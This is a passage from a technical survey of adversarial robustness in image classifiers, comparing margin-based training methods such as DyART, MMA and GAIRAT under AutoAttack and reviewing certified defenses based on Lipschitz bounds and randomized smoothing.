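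A network with masked gradients can still have some real robustness. *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, a 2019 method by Atzmon and colleagues, increases the distance from an input to a point on the decision boundary, which need not be the nearest one. Croce and Hein found that its CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy and 40.22% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255). The input gradient was zero in almost every coordinate until they divided the logits by a constant. The 39-point gap between the two attacks is nearly as wide as for the linearized loss.

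### Did the margin gradient make the difference?

DyART is the only method in the table with substantial accuracy under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues attribute this to its more accurate gradient of the margin. The network that used FAB distances and the soft boundary scored 0%, but the gradient may not explain the whole difference. DyART also used burn-in, the exponential cost and $\lambda = 1000$. The FAB networks apparently used none of these, because their settings came from tuning the plain linearized loss, where $\lambda = 25$ worked best.

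The linearized network with $\lambda = 1000$ shares DyART's burn-in, cost function and weight, but it uses the gradient at the clean input to measure distance instead of searching for a boundary point. No two rows differ only in the margin gradient, so the table can't isolate its effect. Isolating it would require a network that matches DyART in everything except that gradient. The paper also doesn't explain how the FAB versions passed the measured distance back to the network's weights.

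Using DyART's loss was not enough by itself to make a network robust to AutoAttack. In the same search, which varied learning rates and batch sizes but not the loss, the DyART network with the highest clean accuracy (84.89%) had 18.77% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy and only 0.01% under AutoAttack.

Like DyART, MMA training takes the gradient at an approximate boundary point, but it omits the factor that weights each example correctly. Its networks still keep more than 40% accuracy under AutoAttack. Taking the gradient near the boundary instead of at the clean input therefore seems to matter more than weighting each example exactly. This agrees with the derivation, in which freezing the denominator causes an error at the clean input but none at the boundary. The comparison is loose because the MMA networks had a different architecture.

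Brooks and colleagues did not train VGG-16 with a fixed budget, so their experiment doesn't show whether DyART improves on ordinary adversarial training for that network. DyART did reduce clean accuracy substantially, by 16 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

### MMA training under AutoAttack

Ding and colleagues reported 47.18% robust accuracy at 8/255 for their CIFAR-10 network with a threshold of 32/255. Croce and Hein measured 41.44% for the same network. The separate parts of AutoAttack gave these results:

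| Attack | Robust accuracy of the MMA network |
|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 50.12% |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 41.74% |
| Targeted FAB | 42.47% |
| Square Attack | 55.53% |
| All four | 41.44% |

Targeting each rival class in turn accounted for most of the difference in robust accuracy. Without targets, APGD on DLR gave a robust accuracy of 50.26%, about the same as with cross-entropy. Since DLR doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, large logits can't explain why the untargeted attack failed. The attack probably kept moving toward a class whose boundary was not the nearest.

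The attacks that Ding and colleagues used overstated the robustness of the MMA network by almost six points, but that of the published TRADES network hardly at all. They measured 52.9% robust accuracy for the TRADES network, and AutoAttack later measured 53.08% at the slightly smaller budget of 0.031. The overstatement for MMA also casts doubt on the mean margins calculated from their results, which were 8.9/255 for MMA training and 8.1/255 for training with a fixed budget of 8/255. Lowering the MMA network's accuracy by six points at several budgets would remove MMA training's lead, unless the fixed-budget network also lost accuracy.

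In other settings, the original figures for MMA training were close to correct. For $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy only from 66.18% to 66.09%. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 92.59% to 91.40%.

Xu and colleagues retrained MMA on WideResNet-28-10, which is two and a half times as wide as the original network, and measured 44.02% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is higher than the original network's accuracy but far below the 53.20% that ordinary adversarial training reached in the same experiment.

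### DyART against fixed budgets

Xu and colleagues included the retrained MMA network in a larger comparison on WideResNet-28-10, running AutoAttack at five budgets. The last column gives the mean margin, estimated from the area under each curve with margins capped at 16/255. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Mean margin (1/255) |
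|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 85.65 | 79.08 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 | 8.3 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 77.69 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 | 8.6 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 74.24 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 | 7.3 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 79.21 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 | 8.6 |

At 8/255, DyART leads TRADES by 0.41 percentage points, or 41 of the 10,000 test images. The lead also depends on DyART's settings. Xu and colleagues list twelve combinations of $\alpha$, $r_0$ and $\lambda$ for this architecture, with robust accuracies from 53.50% to 54.82%, and six of the twelve beat the TRADES result. They list only one setting for TRADES, which might also have improved with more tuning.

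DyART's advantage over TRADES is clearer in clean accuracy, where it leads by 2.6 points. Ordinary adversarial training is a better comparison because its clean accuracy nearly matches DyART's. DyART's lead over it in robust accuracy grows with the perturbation budget, from 0.1 points at 2/255 to 1.5 at 8/255 and 4.7 at 16/255. The estimated mean margin rises by only about 0.3/255, or 3%, which is a modest gain for a method that targets margins directly and takes about twice as long per training step.

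TRADES scores higher at 12/255 and 16/255, but this result also depends on the settings. When the threshold $r_0$ is raised from 16/255 to 20/255, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\lambda = 800$, DyART beats TRADES at those budgets, scoring 37.85% and 23.88%. It roughly ties with TRADES at 8/255 (54.22%) and still has slightly higher clean accuracy (83.56%). TRADES might catch up if trained with a budget above 8/255, but the experiment did not test this.

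Changing the normalization layers and shortening the training had a larger effect than changing the method. In a second set of runs, Xu and colleagues used group normalization, which computes its averages within each image rather than across a batch, and trained for 100 epochs instead of 200. DyART fell to 50.03% at 8/255, TRADES to 49.29% and ordinary adversarial training to 46.27%. DyART kept its narrow lead over TRADES and was ahead at all five budgets.

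On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, DyART also came first at every budget. At 8/255 it scored 18.02%, compared with 16.76% for TRADES and 16.46% for adversarial training. DyART's lead across two datasets and two kinds of normalization makes a small real advantage plausible.

With 10 million additional training images from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, DyART on WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.89% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.69% clean accuracy. The extra images added 9.2 points of robust accuracy, more than twenty times DyART's lead over TRADES.

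### GAIRAT and the attack that lowered its score

Some methods keep a fixed perturbation budget but give more weight to examples near the boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced one of them, GAIRAT. Its rationale is that even large networks have difficulty fitting adversarial examples, so training should use their limited capacity on the images that are easiest to attack.

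GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps at which the network still classifies it correctly. If this count is $\kappa$ out of $K$ steps, one of the proposed weights for the image's adversarial loss is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ shifts the point at which the weight starts to fall. With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, an image that fails after one step has a weight of almost 1, and one that lasts for five steps has a weight of 0.5. An image that survives all ten has a weight of about 0.00005, so training practically ignores it. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they average 1, and it uses equal weights for an initial period.

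The step count is a crude measure of distance. Xu and colleagues ran GAIRAT with steps of 0.007 and a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. A coordinate that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the budget's limit on the fifth step, and later steps can change the perturbation's direction but can't make it larger. Lasting nine steps instead of six is therefore weak evidence of a greater distance. All images with margins above 8/255 also have the same count, whether the margin is 9/255 or 30/255.

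GAIRAT nearly stops training on an image once the attack at the budget fails to make the network misclassify it. MMA training and DyART continue well beyond that point, to thresholds of 32/255 and 16/255 respectively in these experiments. Under GAIRAT, an image can remain only just inside the correct region because training does little more to increase the network's confidence on it.

GAIRAT initially had a reported accuracy of 53.76% on CIFAR-10 without additional data, under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained it and changed the attack only by multiplying the network's logits by 10 before computing cross-entropy.

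| Training | PGD, 20 steps | Same, logits × 10 | PGD, 40 steps, 5 restarts | Same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Scaling up the logits made the attack about ten points stronger on GAIRAT but weaker on the other two networks. GAIRAT falls from first place to last when the networks are ranked by the lowest figure in each row.

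Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to a stronger input gradient. However, their version of PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so increasing the gradient's size without changing its direction would not affect the attack. A change in direction is a more likely cause. The cross-entropy gradient pushes toward all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the true class has logit 1, its strongest rival has 0.8 and eight other classes have 0. The strongest rival then has only 22% of the wrong classes' total probability, so the other eight largely determine the attack's direction. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises that share to 99.7%, which directs the attack toward the strongest rival.

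This explanation requires GAIRAT's logits to be small, which is plausible if training stops rewarding confidence once an image survives the attack. The linearized loss has the opposite problem, where the logits are probably too large. AutoAttack's DLR loss avoids both problems.

Running PGD for longer would not have exposed the weakness. Hitaj and colleagues note that 200 very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so an evaluator who checked only whether more steps lowered it further would have concluded that PGD had converged.

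They did not run AutoAttack on the network trained without additional data, but predicted that it would do badly. Xu and colleagues later trained their own GAIRAT network and measured 38.16% accuracy under AutoAttack, 15 percentage points below ordinary adversarial training.

A different GAIRAT network scores 59.64% on RobustBench, but essentially all of its high score comes from training on additional, originally unlabeled images that another network had labeled. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 paper that introduced this dataset for adversarial training, has an entry with the same architecture and no GAIRAT weights that scores 59.53%.

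### Weights from logit margins and from mistakes

MAIL (2021) also gives more weight to vulnerable examples but identifies them by their logit margins. This avoids the coarse step count, but logit margins may rank examples in a different order from input-space margins. MART (2020) makes a simpler distinction, treating misclassified examples differently from correctly classified ones.

The next table compares the three methods with training without their weights. It lists robust accuracies from Xu and colleagues under AutoAttack at 8/255, with arrows pointing from the baseline to the weighted method.

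| Method | Baseline | Batch normalization | Group normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Adversarial training | 53.20% → 38.16% | 46.27% → 37.77% |
| MAIL with TRADES | TRADES | 54.28% → 50.14% | 49.29% → 48.64% |
| MART | Adversarial training | 53.20% → 52.91% | 46.27% → 48.06% |

Only MART beats its baseline. It does so with group normalization, where its clean accuracy is more than four points lower, and on Tiny-ImageNet with batch normalization, where it scored 17.79% against 16.46% for adversarial training. MART uses the least information about distance, so these results don't suggest that the gains come from ranking examples by an estimated margin.

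GAIRAT and MAIL both rely on a poor proxy for the margin, and GAIRAT's weights fall almost to zero, so their failure doesn't rule out giving small margins priority. But DyART, which measures distances with a search, did no better at 8/255 when it gave small margins extra weight, so there is little evidence that doing so helps at that budget.

### What makes the leading defenses robust

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 networks defended against $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 and ranked them by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. The table shows some of them. WideResNet names give the depth and then the width.

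| Rank | Training | WideResNet | Additional images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRADES, scaled up | 94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 10 | TRADES, better generated images | 28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 18 | DyART | 28-10 | 10 million generated | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| 35 | GAIRAT | 28-10 | Real images | 89.36% | 59.64% |
| 54 | MART | 28-10 | Real images | 87.50% | 56.29% |
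| 67 | TRADES | 34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 79 | Adversarial training | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 84 | MMA | 28-4 | None | 84.36% | 41.44% |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) produced the leading network. It used the TRADES loss with ten PGD steps and a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255, so the method doesn't measure margins. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. All top ten entries depend on generated images, either in their own training or in that of a network they build on.

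DyART is 3.4 points less robust than the tenth-placed network, which has the same architecture, but DyART's clean accuracy is 1.3 points higher. This isn't a fair test of the two losses, because DyART used half as many generated images, and Xu and colleagues trained it for fewer epochs and did not tune its settings for the larger dataset. With the same images and training time, either loss could produce the more robust network.

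Robust accuracy also rises with network size when the amount of generated data is fixed. Three entries from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), all trained with 100 million generated images, reach 58.50% with an 18-layer residual network, 63.38% with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with WideResNet-70-16.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the effects of size and data together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images from seven generators of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack to the formula

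$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted exponents. $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. In a simpler analysis of one good generator, the best use of ten times as much computation was a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large.

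The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many as the current leading model used. A prediction so far beyond the data is very uncertain. The formula also describes TRADES on wide residual networks, and a different loss or architecture might follow another curve.

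A small study with human participants suggests a similar ceiling for another reason. People classified about 90% of the adversarial images correctly, and Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the errors to perturbations that changed the images so that they no longer matched their original labels. In one example, people no longer saw a horse in an image labeled "horse". A margin above 8/255 would be a mistake for such an image, because the network would have to keep predicting "horse" after the horse was no longer recognizable. Margin methods with thresholds of 16/255 or 32/255 encourage margins that large.

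### Attacks designed for particular margin methods

Researchers have tested GAIRAT with an attack designed for it, the logit-scaling attack. RobustBench lists no robust accuracy lower than AutoAttack's for DyART, MMA training or MART. The figures for MAIL, which isn't on the leaderboard, also come from AutoAttack.

Adaptive attacks have lowered the scores of several other entries. MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network's activations, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack when applied to the leading network. An attack that replaced the modified part with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered this to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's score. Another network, which has a component based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% robust accuracy under perturbations transferred from the network it was built on.

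If DyART's score dropped by just one point and TRADES kept its score, DyART would fall behind TRADES on WideResNet-28-10. Some evidence suggests that DyART's figures are sound. RobustBench doesn't flag its AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable, whereas it lists the status of MMA's result as unknown. On VGG-16, the other three attacks in AutoAttack lowered DyART's accuracy by only 0.28 points after APGD on cross-entropy, so the masking that affected the linearized losses was absent there.

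## Training for margins that can be proved

A stronger attack could still lower any of these scores, but no attack can overturn a certificate, because it is a proof. Some training methods compute a provable lower bound on each example's margin, instead of running an attack, and train the network to increase that bound.

### A certificate from the logit margin

A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never moves the output by more than $Lr$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, apply this to the whole vector of logits, with both distances in $\ell_2$. If a perturbation $\delta$ changes the true class's logit by $a$ and a rival's by $b$, then $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \leq L\|\delta\|_2$. The logit margin falls most when the true logit drops and the rival's rises by the same amount, $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$ each. The total fall is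 then $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$, so the prediction for a correctly classified input cannot change within

$$r(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Leaving out the $\sqrt{2}$ can produce a false certificate. Suppose two classes have scores $4x_1$ and $4x_2$, so that $L = 4$. At the input $(0.5, 0)$, the logit margin is 2. The nearest point where the scores tie is $(0.25, 0.25)$, at a distance of $2/(4\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.354$. Dividing the margin by $L$ alone would give 0.5.

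The factor can also make the formula underestimate the distance to the boundary. If the second logit is always zero, $L$ is still 4 and the formula still gives 0.354, but the boundary is now 0.5 away. Bounding the slope of the difference between the two logits, instead of the slope of the whole vector, corrects this. The difference has a Lipschitz constant of $4\sqrt{2}$ in the first case and 4 in the second, and dividing the logit margin by that constant gives the exact distance in both cases.

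The certificate resembles the linearized distance, but its denominator is a bound on the slope everywhere instead of the slope at the input. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither the certificate nor the linearized distance.

The exact value of $L$ is hard to compute for a deep network, but multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound, because ReLU units never increase distances. This bound can be far larger than $L$. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but with ReLU units between them $L$ is 1. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded in 2017 that global bounds would be too coarse for deep networks. But a network trained on the bound can learn weights for which it is fairly tight.

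### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues choose a target radius $c$, add $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to every logit except that of the true class, and then apply the usual loss. If the logits are 5, 3 and 2, with the true class first, $L = 4$ and $c = 0.5$, the other two logits become 5.83 and 4.83. The example then counts as misclassified in the loss because its certified radius of 0.354 is below the target. Lowering the loss both raises the logit margin and reduces the bound on $L$. Estimating the bound during training takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

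On MNIST, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02 with training for provable margins. DeepFool's median perturbation for the ordinary network was 0.97, so that network's median margin is at most 0.97, while the other network's is at least 1.02. This proves that the median margin grew. Comparing DeepFool perturbations for the two networks could not have proved it, because an attack gives only an upper bound on the margin.

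Most of the improvement in the certificate came from a tighter bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the computed constant was about 40 times the true one for the ordinary network. After training with their method, it was 1.4 times the true one, and DeepFool's perturbations were typically 1.72 times as long as the certified radius.

The method worked less well on a 16-layer wide residual network for SVHN. Clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for ordinary training with weight decay, and just over half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. A Carlini and Wagner attack with perturbations of length 0.5, more than 17 times that radius, failed on 55% of the images. The attack used 100 iterations and no restarts, so it probably missed some adversarial examples, but much of the difference between the certified radius and the attack result must come from the loose bound.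 A modified network with a target radius of 0.1 had a median certified radius above 0.08, but its clean accuracy was only 86%.

### Tighter bounds and better-calibrated losses

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, bound the slope for each pair of classes separately. Their certified radius is

$$\underline{R}(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{L_{yj}},$$

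where $L_{yj}$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $f_y - f_j$. They add a decreasing function of a smoothed $\underline{R}$ to the cross-entropy of correctly classified examples. DyART's loss has the same form, but here a formula replaces the search for the nearest boundary point.

They also improve the bound itself by writing each ReLU as $z/2 + |z|/2$. The linear halves of neighboring layers combine into one matrix, so the bound can take account of layers that partly cancel. For two weight matrices with ReLU units between them it becomes

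$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W_1 W_0\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|.$$

In the example of the two layers that undo each other, this gives 2.5 instead of 4. On the paper's MNIST network, the crudest bound, $\sqrt{2}$ times the product of the layer norms, was about 2,760, while the new pairwise bounds averaged 64.

With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.58 on MNIST, the network had 96.3% clean accuracy and 63.4% certified accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly with a certified radius above the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 36/255, the figures were 74.8% and 64.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method certified 18.0% of images at 36/255, while an earlier method based on local Lipschitz bounds certified 23.4% and had much higher clean accuracy.

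Pushing the Lipschitz constant down can make a network too smooth to fit the data. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, trace part of the problem to the loss. Reducing $L$ also shrinks the range of the logits, while cross-entropy still expects logits on a fixed scale. They therefore divide the output by $L$ before computing the loss. For two classes with labels $\pm 1$ and a single score $f$, the signed certified distance is $r = y f(x)/L$, and the loss is

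$$\log\!\left(1 + e^{(\epsilon - r)/s}\right) + \lambda L^2, \qquad s = \frac{\epsilon}{\ln((1-p)/p)}.$$

$p$ controls how heavily the loss penalizes examples closer to the boundary than the target distance $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $p = 0.01$, the first term is 4.6 for an example on the boundary, 0.69 for one at the target distance and 0.01 for one at twice that distance. Multiplying $f$ by a constant leaves this term unchanged, so $L$ can be large as long as the logits grow with it. The second term needs only a very small weight.

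On CIFAR-10, replacing an existing method's loss with a new one raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 59.6% to 61.4% for a small convolutional network, and from 64.4% to 65.9% for an 85-layer one. Clean accuracy rose slightly for both, to 77.6% and 78.8%. The new loss brought no gain on CIFAR-10 for another 85-layer network, but Losch and colleagues describe that network's original loss as having similar properties.

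### Enlarging the linear region

For a ReLU network, the linearized distance is exact if it doesn't reach beyond the input's linear region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) builds a certificate from this condition. Let $d_D(x)$ be the linearized distance and $d_B(x)$ the distance to the edge of the region, where the first hidden unit would switch on or off. Within the region, each unit's incoming sum is linear in the input, so the unit's distance from switching is the absolute value of that sum divided by the dual norm of the sum's gradient.

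- If $d_D(x) \leq d_B(x)$, the margin is exactly $d_D(x)$.
- If $d_B(x) < d_D(x)$, the margin is at least $d_B(x)$.

For example, a logit gap of 2 with a gradient of norm 4 gives a linearized distance of 0.5. If some hidden unit has an incoming sum of 0.6 and a gradient of norm 3, it switches at a distance of 0.2, so the certificate is only 0.2.

Regions are tiny in ordinary networks, so the training penalty enlarges both distances:

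$$\frac{[\gamma_B - d_B(x)]_+}{\gamma_B} + \frac{[\gamma_D - d_D(x)]_+}{\gamma_D}.$$

Here $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are target distances, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, so each term is the fraction by which a distance falls short of its target. The second term is nearly the same as the loss of Elsayed and colleagues. The first term keeps the gradient constant over a larger area, which makes the linearized distance more reliable.

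In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, adding the first term to the second raised the average certified $\ell_2$ radius of a network with one hidden layer from 0.31 to 0.50. But it also lowered the average perturbation found by the Carlini and Wagner attack from 1.30 to 0.85. Each network's true average margin lies between its certified radius and the attack's perturbation, so the experiment can't determine which network is more robust.

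Larger regions also help other verification tools, which slow down when many units might switch. The next table gives results, in percent, for a small convolutional network. The certified figures for $\ell_\infty$ combine results from two such tools, one of which was limited to two minutes per image. The certified figures for $\ell_2$ come from a single tool.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
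|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 | Adversarial | 99.2 | 97.0 | 0 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 | Adversarial, larger regions | 98.8 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | Adversarial | 73.0 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | Adversarial, larger regions | 64.6 | 52.1 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.1 | Adversarial | 74.2 | 64.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.1 | Adversarial, larger regions | 62.3 | 56.1 | 46.7 |

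The two MNIST networks look equally robust under attack, but the tools could not certify the first on any image, whereas they determined for each image whether the second was robust. A certified accuracy of zero is therefore not evidence that a network is fragile.

Exact margins also make it possible to measure how much an attack overestimates the margin. Croce and colleagues obtained the exact $\ell_2$ margin of a network with one hidden layer for 12,596 of 12,630 test images of German traffic signs. The Carlini and Wagner attack returned a perturbation at least 10% too long for 18.5% of the test images, and at least 20% too long for 9.1%. The largest error was 235%. This network is unusually easy to analyze, and the region theorem gave no exact margins for their convolutional network on the same data.

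### Maximizing the radius of a noise-smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier less sensitive without restricting its architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and predicts the class that the network returns most often. Two nearby inputs produce heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the vote can't change abruptly between them. If the true class has probability $p_y$ under the noise and its strongest rival has $p_j$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

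$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. This is again a Lipschitz certificate, because each $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_y = 0.9$ and $p_j = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) train on this radius directly. Counting votes gives no useful gradient, so they average the network's class probabilities over the noisy copies, which yields a certificate of the same form. Their loss is the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities plus a hinge penalty on correctly classified examples whose radius is below a target. The hinge also avoids a numerical problem, because the slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ becomes very large near 0 and 1.

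On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, a 110-layer residual network trained with MACER had 81% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 71% at a radius of 0.25 and 59% at 0.5. Its average certified radius was 0.556, compared with 0.416 for training on noisy images alone and 0.538 for adversarial training of the smoothed classifier. This average is the area under the certified accuracy curve, so it is a lower bound on the mean margin. The gain over adversarial training is small and does not hold at every radius. At 0.75, adversarial training certified 47% of images and MACER 43%. MACER took 62 hours to train, compared with 83 for adversarial training on the same machine.

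These certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. They rely on estimates from random samples, so they hold only with high probability. Each prediction takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, which can certify a margin in one forward pass. They see the gap between certified robustness and robustness under attack narrowing. The largest recent improvement comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths exactly, so the product of the layer norms is 1 and gives a fairly tight bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Its training updates keep the matrices nearly orthogonal, which made networks with billions of weights practical.

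The table compares $\ell_2$ certificates on CIFAR-10, in percent. BRONet is a 2025 network that also uses orthogonal layers.

| Network | Additional images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlyab and colleagues | None | 74.8 | 64.2 | – | – |
| Losch and colleagues, 85 layers | None | 78.8 | 65.9 | 51.6 | 38.1 |
| BRONet | None | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | None | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
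| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | Generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

These budgets are small. A length of 36/255 is about 0.14, only slightly more than the median margin of 0.11 that Paiton and colleagues found with their attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

Accuracy measured by attacks is still clearly higher than certified accuracy. The MMA network, trained without additional images, kept 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Its accuracy cannot be lower at the smaller budget of 108/255, or 0.42, so it is at least 10 points above the best certified figure in the table, even though the network has far fewer weights and was trained on less data.

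On ImageNet with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, Hu and colleagues report 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% clean accuracy for a network with two billion weights. In 2020, MACER had reached 43% certified and 64% clean accuracy with a much smaller network and $\sigma = 0.5$. Randomized smoothing therefore still has a large advantage at this budget, if many forward passes and a small chance of error are acceptable.

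### What the gap contains

Part of the gap between certified and attacked accuracy can arise because certified training produces a less robust network, and part because the proof fails for images on which the network is robust. The CIFAR-10 results of Croce and colleagues at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 can be used to roughly separate these two effects, because the two networks compared have the same architecture.

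Adversarial training reached 64.2% accuracy under attack. Adding the penalty for larger regions lowered this to 56.1% and gave 46.7% certified accuracy, 17.5 points below the original accuracy under attack. Of that gap, 8.1 points come from the drop in accuracy under attack, which is probably a real loss of robustness, and clean accuracy fell by even more. The other 9.4 points are images that survived the attack but have no certificate. Their margins may exceed the budget, in which case the bound is too loose, or fall below it, in which case the attack missed an adversarial example.

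The gap between accuracy under attack and provable accuracy varies widely. For Fazlyab and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it was 8 points at radius 36/255, where accuracy under PGD was 72.3%. On MNIST, it was 25 points at radius 1.58, where accuracy under PGD was 88.0%. A tighter proof or a stronger attack could shrink this gap without changing the network, but recovering the lost robustness and clean accuracy requires better training or a better architecture.

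### Detecting adversarial inputs to existing classifiers

The same relation can help protect a network without retraining it. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a small perturbation can't carry an input far past the boundary. If an attack within a budget $\epsilon$ changes the prediction, the logit margin of the new class is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$ minus the original logit margin. Refusing every input whose predicted class leads by no more than $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$ therefore stops all such attacks. In effect, this rule refuses every input without a certificate at $\epsilon$. With $L = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the threshold is 1.41.

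For an ordinary pretrained network, the provable bound on $L$ is so large that the rule would reject nearly every input. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate a local constant from a few points near the input. On a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every adversarial input within the budget tested, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of them. Whether it covers a particular input depends on the original clean image, which a defender doesn't have.

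The detectors can also reject many clean images. At a budget of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of them on the ordinary VGG-16 and 32.2% after adversarial training. Larger margins thus make detection more practical, although rejecting about a third of clean images is still a serious drawback for most uses.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate in one norm can guarantee very little in another. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount has an $\ell_2$ length about 55 times that amount. An $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 0.65/255, far below the usual budget of 8/255. Rotating an image slightly or changing its lighting can produce a much longer $\ell_2$ perturbation than any of these certificates covers.

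A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius. The prediction might change just outside that radius or stay the same much farther out.

Each certificate also applies to a single input. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates the certified accuracy on new images of the same kind, but it may not hold for images from another source. A new image can be certified too, but without the correct label this proves only that the prediction is stable. A wrong prediction, such as classifying a deer as a bird, may also have a large certified radius.
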